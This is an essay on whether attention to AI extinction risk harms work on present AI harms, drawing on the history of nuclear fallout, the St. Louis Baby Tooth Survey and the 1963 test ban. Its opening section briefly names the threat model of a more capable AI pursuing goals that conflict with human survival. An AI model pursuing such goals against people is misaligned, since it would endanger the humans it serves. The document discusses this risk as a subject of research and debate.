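# Does Attention to One Technology Risk Harm Work on Others? AI Compared with Nuclear Weapons, Leaded Gasoline, CFCs and Car Safety

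## The claim that attention to one AI risk harms work on another

The distraction claim is that attention to one risk reduces attention to, or work on, another. In the debate over artificial intelligence, it usually means that talk of human extinction draws attention, money and lawmaking away from harms AI already causes. Critics have made this argument since the early 2020s, and Mills (2026), in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, reports that Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, makes it too. Others think the effect may be the opposite, and that people who start to worry about one danger from AI go on to notice the rest. Both sides have cited earlier technology controversies for support, including the campaigns over nuclear weapons, car safety, leaded gasoline and the gases that damaged the ozone layer.

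### Two kinds of risk, two camps

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a collapse from which civilization never recovers. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, note that philosophers use this broad definition, while most public argument about AI concerns extinction alone. The literature they survey describes two main ways AI could lead to such an outcome. People might cause a catastrophe by accident or by using AI to make weapons such as engineered pathogens, or an AI system more capable than its makers might pursue goals that conflict with human survival.

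Present harms are harms that AI already causes or worsens, such as biased decisions, fraud, surveillance and deepfakes (fabricated images, video or audio of real people). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, finds ample documentation of AI-assisted scams, blackmail and fake intimate imagery, but little systematic data on how common they are. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), written by a largely Chinese group of contributors, lists misuse, false information and failures in critical systems among the risks that already do real damage. It says that nobody yet understands well enough what could trigger catastrophic and existential risks.

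Two research and advocacy communities have formed around these concerns: AI safety, which focuses on catastrophic risk, and AI ethics, which focuses on present harms. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, treats the difference as mostly one of emphasis: safety researchers ask what happens once AI can rival humanity for control, and ethics researchers study bias, privacy, copyright and energy problems in current systems. Häggström, a mathematician who leans to the safety side, also wants to drop the older labels "long-term" and "near-term" because many experts now expect the decisive advances within years.

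Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace AI safety research to the writers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out which causes do the most good. They trace AI ethics research to critical theory and the social study of science. When an AI system causes harm, a safety researcher tends to look for a badly specified objective, while an ethics researcher looks at the institutions behind the system and the old inequities in its data.

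They also mostly work apart. Roytburg and Miller gathered 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, found nearly equal numbers purely about safety (2,874) and purely about ethics (2,959), and calculated that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one group. For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model rate how seriously each of 3,555 papers engaged with the other field, and they themselves checked a sample of the ratings. They classed 95.4% of the papers as disengaged. Only 32 tried to discredit the other side. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe the quarrel as a struggle over scarce attention, public awareness, preparedness and funding, but these figures show only that two fairly separate groups of researchers exist, not that one grows at the other's expense. Many people also belong to neither group or to both. In *Views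 on AI Aren't Binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas call the division into two camps a false binary that makes opponents easier to stereotype.

### The argument from finite attention

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, published in the magazine Noema in 2023, gives a detailed account of how attention to one AI risk would harm work on another. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research group, had just released a one-sentence statement that called for making it a global priority to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The article accepts that some research on extinction is worthwhile but disputes the priority the statement gives it.

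Their argument starts from scarcity. A government can pass only so many laws in a year, academics can think about only so many problems, and funders have to choose what to support. Attention is scarce too, and because people take cues from one another about where to direct it, a society's concern collects on a few subjects. On this account, journalists, officials and younger researchers learn from a letter about extinction what serious people worry about, and they adjust their own priorities in response.

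Extinction has an unusual advantage when risks compete for attention. Suppose someone ranks problems by multiplying how bad an outcome is by how likely it is, and treats human extinction as infinitely bad. Any probability above zero then gives an infinite product, so extinction outranks every finite harm, even a certain one. Richards and colleagues compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that the threat of eternal damnation makes belief in God prudent no matter how doubtful God's existence. They add that societies do not set priorities this way. A large asteroid could wipe out humanity, yet governments spend relatively little on preventing a strike because likelier problems, such as climate change, take priority.

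Rules that lawmakers write with superintelligence (AI better than people at almost any cognitive task) in mind may also suit today's problems badly. Limits on the open release of AI models make sense to someone who fears an autonomous system spreading beyond human control. But Richards and colleagues warn that the same limits could hinder efforts to make AI transparent or prevent monopolies.

They conclude that priority for existential risk may impair work on known harms, and that "the converse is not true." If attention is limited, an hour spent on biased hiring software is also an hour lost to research on extinction, so scarcity alone doesn't justify the asymmetry. It also depends on the belief that extinction is very unlikely and that people would have many chances to intervene first, so that repairing today's flawed systems also helps prevent catastrophe. A reader who thinks extinction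 is more likely, or who doubts that today's repairs would hold against a much more capable system, has little reason to accept the asymmetry.

People who take cues from one another can move together from indifference about AI to interest in it, as well as from present harms to extinction. Richards and colleagues partly concede this when they write that talk of rogue AI does draw policymakers and the public to AI safety, though they worry it may backfire. So the claim depends on how much of the attention that extinction attracts is new.

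Whether such a loss would be worth accepting is a separate question. Häggström thinks it may matter more whether the existential risk is real, since an imaginary danger deserves no resources, while a real one might justify some neglect of other problems. Earlier controversies can be evidence about whether attention to one risk harms work on another, but not about whether AI threatens extinction.

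### How work on one risk can hurt or help another

The word "distraction" covers several processes that work differently and produce different evidence. It also leaves out the ways one campaign can help another.

| Process | What happens | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Crowding out | One issue takes attention, money, people or legislative time that another would have had | A town council argues about parking all evening and never reaches the broken streetlights |
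| Risk trade-off | A remedy for one risk increases another | A family seals its drafty windows and the house grows moldy |
| False reassurance | A partial remedy lowers concern while the larger danger remains | A homeowner installs a smoke alarm and stops worrying about the old wiring |
| Deliberate diversion | An interested party promotes one risk or cause in order to draw attention from another | A landlord answers complaints about the boiler by starting a quarrel over noise |
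| Spillover | One campaign passes on concern, knowledge, people, money or legal tools to another | Parents who read food labels because of a nut allergy begin to notice the salt |
| Shared remedy | One measure reduces two risks at once | Washing hands prevents both colds and stomach bugs |

Crowding out can happen only if attention or resources are limited. A risk trade-off doesn't require such a limit. The release restrictions that worry Richards and colleagues could do damage even if interest in every AI problem doubled. False reassurance requires a remedy that works in part, or seems to. Roytburg and Miller mention a roughly similar criticism, called "safetywashing," of researchers who substitute benchmark scores for judgments about values.

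Accusations of deliberate diversion are common, and they depend on motive. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), the AI researcher Timnit Gebru accuses technology executives of marketing their systems as superintelligent and lobbying to police themselves in order to escape liability under existing laws. Lennard's *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (2026) also criticizes technology executives. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that this would be a sensible plan, since a company that frightens the public about AI is likely to face more regulation. Richards and colleagues do not allege a scheme and think most of those raising the alarm are sincere. But sincere warnings can still crowd out other issues, because they take up as much news coverage as cynical ones. And proof that a company meant to change the subject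 would not show that it succeeded.

Even the critics name a shared remedy. Richards and colleagues expect everyone to agree on keeping autonomous AI out of the chain of command for nuclear weapons. Häggström quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who argued more broadly in December 2022 that people who want less racist AI and people who fear lethal AI have the same problem, because the leading companies do not know how to control their systems. But the overlap has limits. Swoboda and colleagues note that removing bias and toxic material from training data may be a priority for someone concerned with present harms but look useless to someone concerned with extinction.

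### Häggström's model, with numbers

Häggström puts crowding out and spillover into one simple model. Two neighboring fields, A (AI safety) and B (AI ethics), belong to a larger field C, which here is all systematic thinking about what AI does to society. If C has a fixed pool of attention and resources, B loses whatever A gains. But a surge of interest in A might persuade people that C as a whole matters. The pool then grows, and some of the new attention may reach B.

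Suppose, for illustration, that the public gives AI risk 100 units of attention, 30 to existential risk and 70 to present harms. If attention to existential risk then rises to 60, present harms get whatever remains of the total.

| | Total | Existential risk | Present harms | Present harms' share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 30 | 70 | 70% |
| After, fixed total | 100 | 60 | 40 | 40% |
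| After, break-even | 130 | 60 | 70 | 54% |
| After, larger total | 140 | 60 | 80 | 57% |

The change in attention to present harms equals the change in total attention minus the change in attention to existential risk. Attention to existential risk has grown by 30 units, so attention to present harms falls if the total grows by less than 30 and rises if the total grows by more.

A topic's share of coverage is a poor guide to whether it has lost coverage. If the total grows from 100 units to 140 and present harms go from 70 to 80, their share still drops from 70% to 57%. A study showing that extinction fills a growing part of the news about AI would therefore not, by itself, show that coverage of anything else had fallen. The rise from 70 to 80 could also be the net result of two opposite effects, if talk of extinction took 15 units away from present harms and brought them 25 new ones.

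The hardest part is choosing the point of comparison. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, raised interest in AI generally. Suppose that its release alone, with no talk of extinction, would have raised attention to present harms from 70 to 90. An actual figure of 80 is then a loss of 10, even though it is higher than the original 70, and the break-even total rises from 130 to 150.

Attention is also more limited in some settings than in others. A legislature has limited time, whereas newspapers can drop other stories to make room for AI and donors can bring in money from outside the field. Crowding out therefore seems more likely in legislatures than in newspapers or philanthropy. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) observes that experimental evidence weighs against simple distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas,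 funding and regulatory attention. Häggström's essay calls the direction of the effect an unanswered empirical question. In a book chapter under the same title, Häggström (2026) argues that the perceived conflict rests mostly on misunderstandings.

### Why people look to history

Attention to extinction from AI surged in the spring of 2023, so researchers have fewer than four years of data. Laws often take longer than that to pass, and effects on health or employment can take longer still. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a related "evidence dilemma," in which policymakers who act early may lock in measures that do not work, while those who wait for proof may leave people exposed. Older controversies have run for decades, so researchers can look up which laws passed, who paid for what, and in some cases how many people fell ill.

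People in the AI dispute already draw comparisons with other issues, mostly in passing. The Center for AI Safety listed AI alongside nuclear war and pandemics. Swoboda and colleagues point to the tobacco and energy industries, whose executives usually played risks down, and remark that no one finds it odd when climate summits put global warming ahead of habitat loss and air pollution. Bristow and colleagues cite the climate and coronavirus disputes as warnings about how division harms a collective response. These comparisons are suggestive, but they do not show what happened to the issue that got less attention.

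Four controversies have a long enough record to test the claim. Opponents of nuclear weapons were concerned with both a war that might end civilization and fallout, the radioactive material that a nuclear explosion spreads through the air and onto the ground. Car safety became a national cause in the United States from 1965, while the same manufacturers also faced demands to reduce smog and, later, to improve fuel economy. Refiners began adding tetraethyl lead to gasoline in 1923 to stop engine knock, and leaded gasoline began to leave American pumps in the 1970s, partly because of rules aimed at smog. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, came under suspicion in 1974 of destroying stratospheric ozone, and the campaign against them overlapped with alarm about nuclear winter and climate change.

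### What would count as evidence of harm

In each case, harm to work on a second risk means less attention or funding, weaker laws, or worse health outcomes than there would otherwise have been. That comparison is hard to make, but Swoboda and colleagues offer a useful method. For every effect that critics attribute to talk of existential risk, they ask whether the effect exists, whether that talk caused it, and whether it takes anything away from work on present harms. One of their examples is the charge that talk of extinction inflates investment in AI. The charge passes the first test, since funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. It is weaker on the other two, because ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the money than fear of extinction, and more investment could pay for work on both kinds of risk.

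Historians cannot know how the 1960s would have gone without a particular campaign, but they can compare countries that had the campaign with countries that did not, check whether attention to the second issue faded before or after attention to the first rose, and read the papers of officials and donors to see whether anyone dropped one cause to take up another. A fall in attention is weak evidence on its own, because concern also fades when people solve a problem. Levels of exposure and illness are better evidence, though they change slowly and have many causes. The best evidence of deliberate diversion is correspondence that reveals the intention. Evidence of false reassurance would be a drop in concern after a partial remedy while the danger remained unchanged.

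The surviving records are also more likely to show spillover than crowding out. When a campaign passes its staff, money or legal tools to the next one, it leaves letters, payrolls and statutes behind. Crowding out may leave no such records if its only effect is that nobody drafts a bill or proposes a study. A historian who finds many cases of spillover and few of crowding out therefore has some evidence that spillover is more common, but the difference in counts overstates it.

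## 1945–1963: nuclear fallout and the start of mass environmental concern

Public alarm about nuclear weapons was at first about war. After the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, many of the scientists who had built the bomb warned that cities had no defense against it and called for international control. A few specialists also thought about radioactivity. *I gave my baby tooth to science* (Alvarez and Mangano, 2021) quotes researchers at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, who speculated in 1945 that "the most worldwide destruction could come from radioactive poisons." They suspected that exploding 10,000 megatons (equivalent to 10 billion tons of TNT) in the open air might be enough to threaten human life. Fallout was therefore first discussed as a possible cause of extinction, and it became a worry about food only in 1954.

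### Bravo and the Lucky Dragon

On March 1, 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb code-named Bravo at Bikini, an atoll in the Marshall Islands. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, a collection of declassified papers, report that the testers expected a yield of 8 megatons and got 15, roughly a thousand times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Fallout made about 5,000 square miles hazardous to human life. It fell on the people of nearby atolls and on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, whose crew became ill. Radiation contributed to the death of the boat's radio operator.

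The danger in Japan then spread from the crew to anyone who ate fish, giving people who would never go near a test site a reason to worry about their food. *The Power of a Book*, by the historian Mark Stoll for the Environment & Society Portal, reports that radioactive catches from the *Lucky Dragon* and other boats were sold and eaten before anyone realized they were contaminated.

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons program, denied that the tests harmed anyone's health, but its officials knew of reasons for concern. Alvarez and Mangano report that in November 1954 the head of its biology and medicine division told the commission's advisers that radioactive iodine from that spring's Pacific tests had reached thyroid glands across the United States, and that strontium-90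 had increased in New York's milk. The commission was also running a secret study, Project Sunshine, that collected more than 1,500 samples of human tissue. Many came from dead children in Europe and Australia whose parents had not consented.

By 1956 strontium-90 had entered presidential politics. According to *Incisors in the heartland* (Mangano, 2011), Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic candidate, called it "the most dreadful poison in the world."

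### How strontium-90 got from a bomb into a tooth

Every nuclear explosion produces strontium-90, a radioactive form of the metal strontium. The Committee for Nuclear Information's *Baby Tooth Survey*, a booklet for the public in St. Louis, Missouri, explains how it reaches children. The mushroom cloud carries it into the stratosphere, and rain and snow gradually bring it down. Strontium behaves chemically much like calcium, so plants take up both from the soil. Cows eat the plants and pass both into their milk, which supplied about half the strontium-90 in the human diet. A child's body builds the strontium into growing bones and teeth along with the calcium.

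Strontium-90 stays in bone for a long time. Half of it decays in about 28 years, and the particles it gives off can penetrate the bone marrow, where blood cells form.

Teeth are especially useful for measuring this. Bone slowly replaces its minerals, but the crown of a tooth keeps what it had when it formed. A baby tooth that falls out at age seven therefore preserves a record of what the mother ate during pregnancy and what the child drank in infancy. Harold Rosenthal, the Washington University chemist who analyzed the St. Louis teeth, found a simple relationship between teeth and milk. As Rosenthal, in *Implications of Environmental Strontium 90 Accumulation in Teeth and Bone of Children*, gives it:

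strontium-90 in the tooth crown = K × strontium-90 in milk

Both amounts are in picocuries (trillionths of a curie, a unit of radioactivity) per gram of calcium, and K depends on the kind of tooth. For the incisors of bottle-fed babies, K was 0.63, so milk with 10 picocuries per gram of calcium would produce teeth with about 6.3. The relationship held both as fallout rose and as it fell, so researchers could tell from a tooth how contaminated a child's milk had been years before.

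### The St. Louis Baby Tooth Survey

The Committee for Nuclear Information began in the spring of 1958, after a federal report suggested that the St. Louis region was a "hot spot" for radioactivity. According to the Missouri Encyclopedia, its 185 founding members included the biologist Barry Commoner, 36 doctors and a dozen ministers and rabbis, and more than half the members were women. That August, the biochemist Herman Kalckar proposed in the journal *Nature* that every country collect baby teeth to track the radiation children were absorbing. The committee began collecting them in December.

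Louise Reiss, a physician, directed the collection. Volunteers, most of them women, handed out forms through schools, libraries and drugstores, and each child who sent in a tooth got a button with the words "I Gave My Tooth to Science." A federal grant of $197,454 paid for a laboratory at Washington University's dental school. The Becker Medical Library's *St. Louis Baby Tooth Survey, 1959-1970* gives totals of nearly 15,000 teeth in the first year and almost 300,000 by the end. Alvarez and Mangano put the final figure at 320,000 and report that about 100,000 of the teeth sat untested in a storage unit until 2001.

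The laboratory sorted the teeth by type, birth date, place and whether the baby had drunk from a bottle or the breast. It then crushed them and tested them in batches, because it could not measure a single tooth accurately. The results came out slowly, since researchers had to wait for children to grow up enough to lose their teeth. Alvarez and Mangano give three dates:

| Year of publication | Children compared | Rise in strontium-90 |
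|---|---|---|
| 1961 | Born in late 1951 and late 1954 | Threefold |
| 1963 | Born in 1951 and 1957 | Sevenfold |
| 1969 | Born in 1950 and 1963 | 20- to 80-fold |

Other accounts give rises of 30, 50 or 100 times. The multiples vary partly because the starting level was close to zero, so a small change in that figure makes a large difference to the ratio. The measured amounts are more informative. Incisors from bottle-fed children born in late 1951 contained 0.188 picocuries of strontium-90 per gram of calcium, and Rosenthal found an average peak of 10.6 for those born around the end of 1963, about 56 times as much. Levels in St. Louis were within the range found elsewhere. In the late 1950s, teeth from Texas and New Orleans contained more strontium-90 than teeth from St. Louis, and teeth from California contained about half as much.

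The survey measured exposure, not disease. Its organizers wanted to follow the children's health for 10 to 15 years, but because the teeth were tested in batches, they could not match a child's illness to that child's own tooth. Federal researchers later tentatively estimated that fallout from the tests may have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States. Fallout was therefore probably already doing appreciable harm, as well as being a symbol of nuclear war.

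### From fallout to pesticides

Rachel Carson was already the most popular nature writer in the United States when *Silent Spring*, her book about the damage done by chemical pesticides, came out in 1962. The first pollutant it names is strontium-90. Carson compares pesticides with fallout throughout, since people could neither see nor avoid either one, and mentions the radio operator of the *Lucky Dragon*. Readers who had spent several years hearing how fallout moved from rain to grass to milk needed little help to understand how an insecticide could spread in a similar way.

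In the 1985 article *Chemical Fallout*, the historian Ralph Lutts argued that the fallout controversy had prepared the public for Carson's book. The earlier history of pesticides gives his argument some support. Stoll points out that hardly anyone noticed when other writers described the misuse of pesticides before Carson. The environmental historian William Cronon adds that Carson herself tried to publish an essay on the subject in the 1940s but could not find a publisher. Fallout is a good candidate for what changed between then and 1962.

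Fallout was probably only one reason for the success of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*. Carson had already written three bestsellers. In 1959 a federal warning about weed killer on cranberries had hurt Thanksgiving sales, and in 1962 Americans learned that thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness, had caused severe birth defects abroad. Fallout had also taught people very little about pesticides. The New Atlantis' *Reading Rachel Carson* quotes a government study, prompted by the book, which found that people had been "generally unaware" of how toxic pesticides were before *Silent Spring* appeared. Most likely, fallout made the idea of an invisible, spreading poison familiar, and Carson persuaded people that it applied to farm chemicals.

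The fallout debate may also have slowed the growth of a shared environmental concern in the 1950s. Experts disagreed so widely about the danger that people could easily believe whichever one suited their politics. The chemist Linus Pauling calculated that the tests through 1958 would eventually produce about a million seriously defective children, while Edward Teller, the physicist often called the father of the hydrogen bomb, wrote in *Life* magazine that the radiation might even be helpful. *Children's Teeth, Collected Decades Ago, Can Show the Damage of Nuclear Testing* (History News Network, 2021) reports both claims and describes how intelligence agencies and congressional committees investigated Pauling and antinuclear groups. Because testing was a matter of national security, a parent who complained about radioactive milk could seem to be siding with the Soviets.

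This may be one reason the St. Louis committee never took an official position on nuclear testing, even though many of its members opposed it. But the argument is stronger for the 1950s than for 1962. Millions of people may have learned to think about contamination because of fallout, while the Cold War discouraged them from organizing against it. Carson could then have reached those people with a subject that raised less suspicion of disloyalty.

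Americans objected to pollution before the atomic bomb. *The Myth of Silent Spring*, a history by Chad Montrie, traces environmental protest back to workers and city dwellers in the nineteenth century. Fallout added a kind of pollution that reached everyone, including people who lived nowhere near a factory.

### The campaign for a test ban

Groups that opposed nuclear testing cited both fallout and the danger of nuclear war as reasons to end it. SANE, the Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, was the leading American organization. Women Strike for Peace grew out of a one-day strike on November 1, 1961, soon after the Soviet Union and then the United States ended a testing moratorium of nearly three years. *The Power of Women Strike for Peace* (Robinson, 2021) gives the organizers' estimate of 50,000 strikers in 60 cities, but adds that the group's own historian could not verify it.

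The strikers' main slogan was "End the Arms Race—Not the Human Race," and another was "Pure Milk Not Poison." Members taught one another to use powdered milk and urged households to threaten to cancel deliveries unless dairies dealt with the contamination. Ethel Taylor, who organized the strike in Philadelphia, objected to testing because it endangered children's health and would escalate the arms race. A complete test ban seemed to address both risks, so campaigners did not have to choose between them.

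The movement was even larger abroad. *The Nuclear Threat Ignored* (Wittner, 1998) estimates that 200,000 people joined antinuclear marches in thirteen countries in the spring of 1962.

Governments had further reasons to negotiate. President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and worried most about China. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to war and made both Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, keener on an agreement. Norman Cousins, the co-chair of SANE, met Kennedy the next month before a trip to see Khrushchev. According to the Arms Control Association's *Looking Back*, Kennedy asked Cousins to convince Khrushchev that a test ban would be an important step toward peaceful relations.

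Disagreement over inspections prevented a complete ban. Seismographs could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. Kennedy was willing to go down to five or six visits a year. Khrushchev offered two or three, and suspected that the inspectors would be spies. Instruments outside a country could detect tests in the air or the sea, so the negotiators left underground tests out of the treaty. They then reached an agreement after only twelve days in Moscow.

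The three governments signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on August 5, 1963, and the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19 in September. The treaty bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and underwater. It allows underground tests if the radioactive debris stays within the testing country's borders, according to the Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*. The signatories declared in the text that they wanted to end "the contamination of man's environment by radioactive substances" (quoted in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Limited or Partial Test Ban Treaty (LTBT/PTBT)*, 2016). France and China refused to sign and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until the 1970s and China until 1980.

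### Did baby teeth persuade Kennedy?

Popular histories often credit the treaty to the Baby Tooth Survey. Stoll writes that the survey convinced Kennedy to negotiate, and St. Louis Community College titled a public lecture *How Baby Teeth Stopped Atomic Bomb Tests* (2025). The claim has some basis, since Alvarez and Mangano report that the survey's results went to Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, who discussed them with the president.

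The dates make it unlikely that the survey was decisive. President Dwight Eisenhower first proposed a ban limited to the atmosphere in April 1959, and the survey published its first measurements in late 1961. Kennedy had entered office promising to end testing. Children lose their first incisors at about six or seven, so in 1963 the survey had few teeth from anyone born after 1957. The 20- to 80-fold rise for children born in 1963 was measured in teeth that had not yet fallen out, or even formed, when the treaty was being negotiated. The Missouri Encyclopedia reports that the survey announced a thirty-fold increase in 1963, before the treaty passed, but Kennedy had already proposed a limited ban in 1961 and 1962. It also suggests that the survey probably contributed to Eisenhower's earlier moratorium, but he announced the moratorium in August 1958, four months before the survey began collecting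 teeth.

Kennedy's *Address to the Nation on the Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963) gave four reasons for the agreement. Fallout was second, after the hope of easing tension with the Soviet Union and before the spread of nuclear weapons and the arms race. Kennedy spoke of children "with cancer in their bones, with leukemia in their blood," but did not mention the tooth survey. A televised speech is an imperfect guide to private motives, but Wiesner's recollections are consistent with it. In a 1986 interview held by the American Archive of Public Broadcasting, Wiesner said Kennedy worried about both fallout and nuclear war. He recalled that women marched outside the White House so regularly that Kennedy would remark, "Your ladies are out there again." Wiesner credited the marchers and SANE with keeping the health hazard in front of Kennedy, and did not mention the survey.

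The tooth survey may have mattered more in the Senate. Eric Reiss, a physician and the husband of the survey's director, cited the buildup of fallout in people's bodies when he testified for the treaty in August 1963, after the three governments had signed it. Commoner later recalled that letters from parents impressed senators because the writers "knew how to spell 'strontium 90'" and could explain why it was dangerous. Commoner had reason to think well of the campaign because he helped run it, and the military chiefs' conditional approval also helped the treaty. Still, the survey was best at educating parents, and it seems more likely that it helped build support for the treaty than that it changed Kennedy's mind.

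### Did fear of the largest risk crowd out everyday pollution?

The clearest evidence of spillover comes from St. Louis. After atmospheric testing stopped, the activists there turned to other kinds of pollution and renamed their group the Committee for Environmental Information. According to the Missouri Encyclopedia, they carried over the strategies they had developed during the tooth survey.

Scientific methods spread too. Cronon describes how the ecologists Howard and Eugene Odum used radioactive isotopes to follow chemicals through food chains. Measuring isotopes later helped the geochemist Clair Patterson show how far lead pollution had spread. In 2019 Marc Weisskopf, a professor of public health at Harvard, won a federal grant to reuse 1,000 of the St. Louis teeth in a study of the effects of early exposure to heavy metals.

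Evidence that attention to fallout crowded out attention to other hazards is harder to find. Pesticides received little attention while fallout filled the news, but that neglect began earlier. Carson failed to find a publisher for her writing on pesticides in the 1940s, before the Bravo test set off the alarm over fallout.

A better example comes from Wiesner, who recalled that after the treaty Kennedy went on a speaking tour intending to talk about the environment, found that audiences were not very interested, and switched to the test ban, which they greeted with enthusiasm. Kennedy spent speaking time on the nuclear issue that he would otherwise have spent on the environment. But Wiesner was remembering this 23 years later, and the story does not show that people would have cared more about the environment if nobody had told them about the bomb.

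Attention to strontium-90 may also have crowded out some attention to iodine-131, another radioactive substance in fallout. Strontium-90 lasts for decades and stays in teeth, which volunteers could collect in envelopes. Iodine-131 collects in the thyroid and mostly decays within weeks, so a tooth survey could not detect it. The National Cancer Institute estimated in 1999 that iodine-131 from the Nevada tests had caused between 11,300 and 212,000 thyroid cancers in Americans exposed before the age of 20. Campaigners knew about iodine-131, and Blanche Posner of Women Strike for Peace named both substances before a congressional committee in 1962. But strontium-90 became more famous, perhaps because it was easier to measure and explain.

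Fallout was the more fully remedied of the two risks. Strontium-90 in St. Louis milk fell from an average of 20 picocuries per gram of calcium in early 1964 to about 9 by 1967, when Rosenthal found it had leveled off, probably because some new fallout was still arriving. The arms race continued, and Burr and Montford conclude that the treaty even made it easier by making underground testing routine. Wiesner remembered Kennedy's sadness at having achieved something important for public health but nothing to stop the buildup of weapons. Within a few years, the mass movement against those weapons had almost vanished.

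## After 1963: protest against nuclear weapons declines and opposition to nuclear power grows

American concern about nuclear war fell quickly after the test ban. In 1959, 64% of Americans called war, especially nuclear war, the country's most urgent problem. By 1965 only 16% did, and the subject soon dropped off the list of urgent problems. The Student Peace Union, whose conventions had drawn hundreds of delegates, disbanded in the spring of 1964 after only 25 people came to the last one. The historian Paul Boyer gathered this evidence in *From Activism to Apathy* (1984) and offered several explanations for the decline. Lawrence Wittner, a historian who also helped lead the campaign group Peace Action, gives a shorter list of explanations that overlaps with Boyer's.

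People may have stopped worrying about nuclear weapons because the treaty reassured them, or because the Vietnam War took over their attention. Only the second explanation would be a case of crowding out.

### Concern fell while the arsenals grew

Boyer first considers the possibility that people relaxed because the danger had shrunk. By 1975, 106 countries had signed the test ban and 99 had signed the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union also agreed to limit their missile defenses and, for five years, the number of their missile launchers.

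But both countries went on testing and building weapons. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* lists 229 American tests from 1964 to 1968, compared with 153 in the previous five years. The earlier total is lower partly because that period included most of the testing moratorium, but the United States had carried out only 151 tests from 1954 to 1958. All countries together carried out about 1,000 tests between 1964 and 1980, almost half of all nuclear tests in history.

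The world's nuclear arsenals grew from about 34,000 warheads in 1963 to 55,000 in 1980, according to estimates by Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen in CNDP India's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*.

| Year | Americans naming war or nuclear war as a leading problem | Nuclear tests worldwide | Warheads worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 64% | 0 (moratorium) | 16,553 |
| 1965 | 16% | 58 | 38,458 |
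| 1969 | 2% | 67 | 38,274 |

The poll figures are not strictly comparable, because in 1969 Gallup asked for the two or three most important problems and counted nuclear war separately from Vietnam, which 63% of people named. Some who would have answered "war" in 1959 probably answered "Vietnam" ten years later. But the drop from 64% to 16% by 1965 is too large for wording alone to explain.

Nearly all the growth in warheads after the mid-1960s was Soviet. The American total peaked at 32,040 in 1966 and fell to 24,304 by 1980, while the Soviet total rose from 4,238 in 1963 to 30,062 in 1980. Meanwhile, American engineers were learning to put several separately aimed warheads on one missile, so the smaller American arsenal was not clearly less dangerous.

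The number of warheads is also a poor measure of how likely anyone is to use them. Boyer grants that relations between the two governments improved after the Cuban missile crisis and that some relaxation was therefore reasonable. The damage the weapons could do grew each year, but war may have become less likely, so nobody can say with confidence whether the overall risk rose or fell.

### Boyer's explanations

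Boyer rejects two popular theories because neither explains why Americans were frightened before 1963, calm for about fifteen years and then frightened again. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton argued that people deaden their feelings about a threat too terrible to face, which he called "psychic numbing." Others blamed the influence of the Pentagon and its contractors. But the threat was just as terrible in 1960 as in 1970, and the contractors were powerful throughout.

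Boyer's first explanation is that people believed the risk had fallen. The *New York Times* ran a banner headline calling the test ban a major step toward easing tension, and later agreements gave the appearance of further progress. A former adviser to the government's arms control agency complained in 1974 that observers had begun to call such diplomacy "cosmetics." I. F. Stone, a left-wing journalist not known for optimism, wrote in 1963 that "Peace has broken out, and hope leaps up again," but by about 1970 he was describing the test ban in *The New York Review of Books* as the outstanding example of a "theater of delusion."

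The bomb also became harder to picture. A fully contained underground explosion releases negligible fallout, as the United Nations notes, though some tests leaked considerable amounts. Parents no longer read about strontium-90 in that week's milk. The psychiatrist Jerome Frank wrote in 1967 that people scarcely thought about missiles because they "cannot be seen, felt, tasted, or smelled." Novelists and filmmakers also lost interest, so people had even fewer reminders. In 1970 two sociologists at the University of Missouri showed students a documentary about the victims of Hiroshima and Nagasaki and found them more opposed to nuclear war immediately afterwards. Boyer suspects the effect soon faded, as it does for drivers who slow down for a few miles after passing a bad accident.

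Enthusiasm for nuclear power may also have contributed to the decline in protest. The United States had 37 nuclear power plants by 1973, and Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission for most of the 1960s, promised cheap electricity, medical wonders and plentiful food. In a 1967 speech called "Need We Fear Our Nuclear Future?" Seaborg answered no, without mentioning weapons. Boyer thinks that images of a helpful atom partly displaced those of a destructive one. The commission was responsible for both reactors and bombs, so its chairman had an interest in moving public attention from bombs to reactors. But Boyer doesn't allege that anyone did this deliberately, and the evidence is mainly speeches and magazine articles, which are a better record of what people heard than of what they believed.

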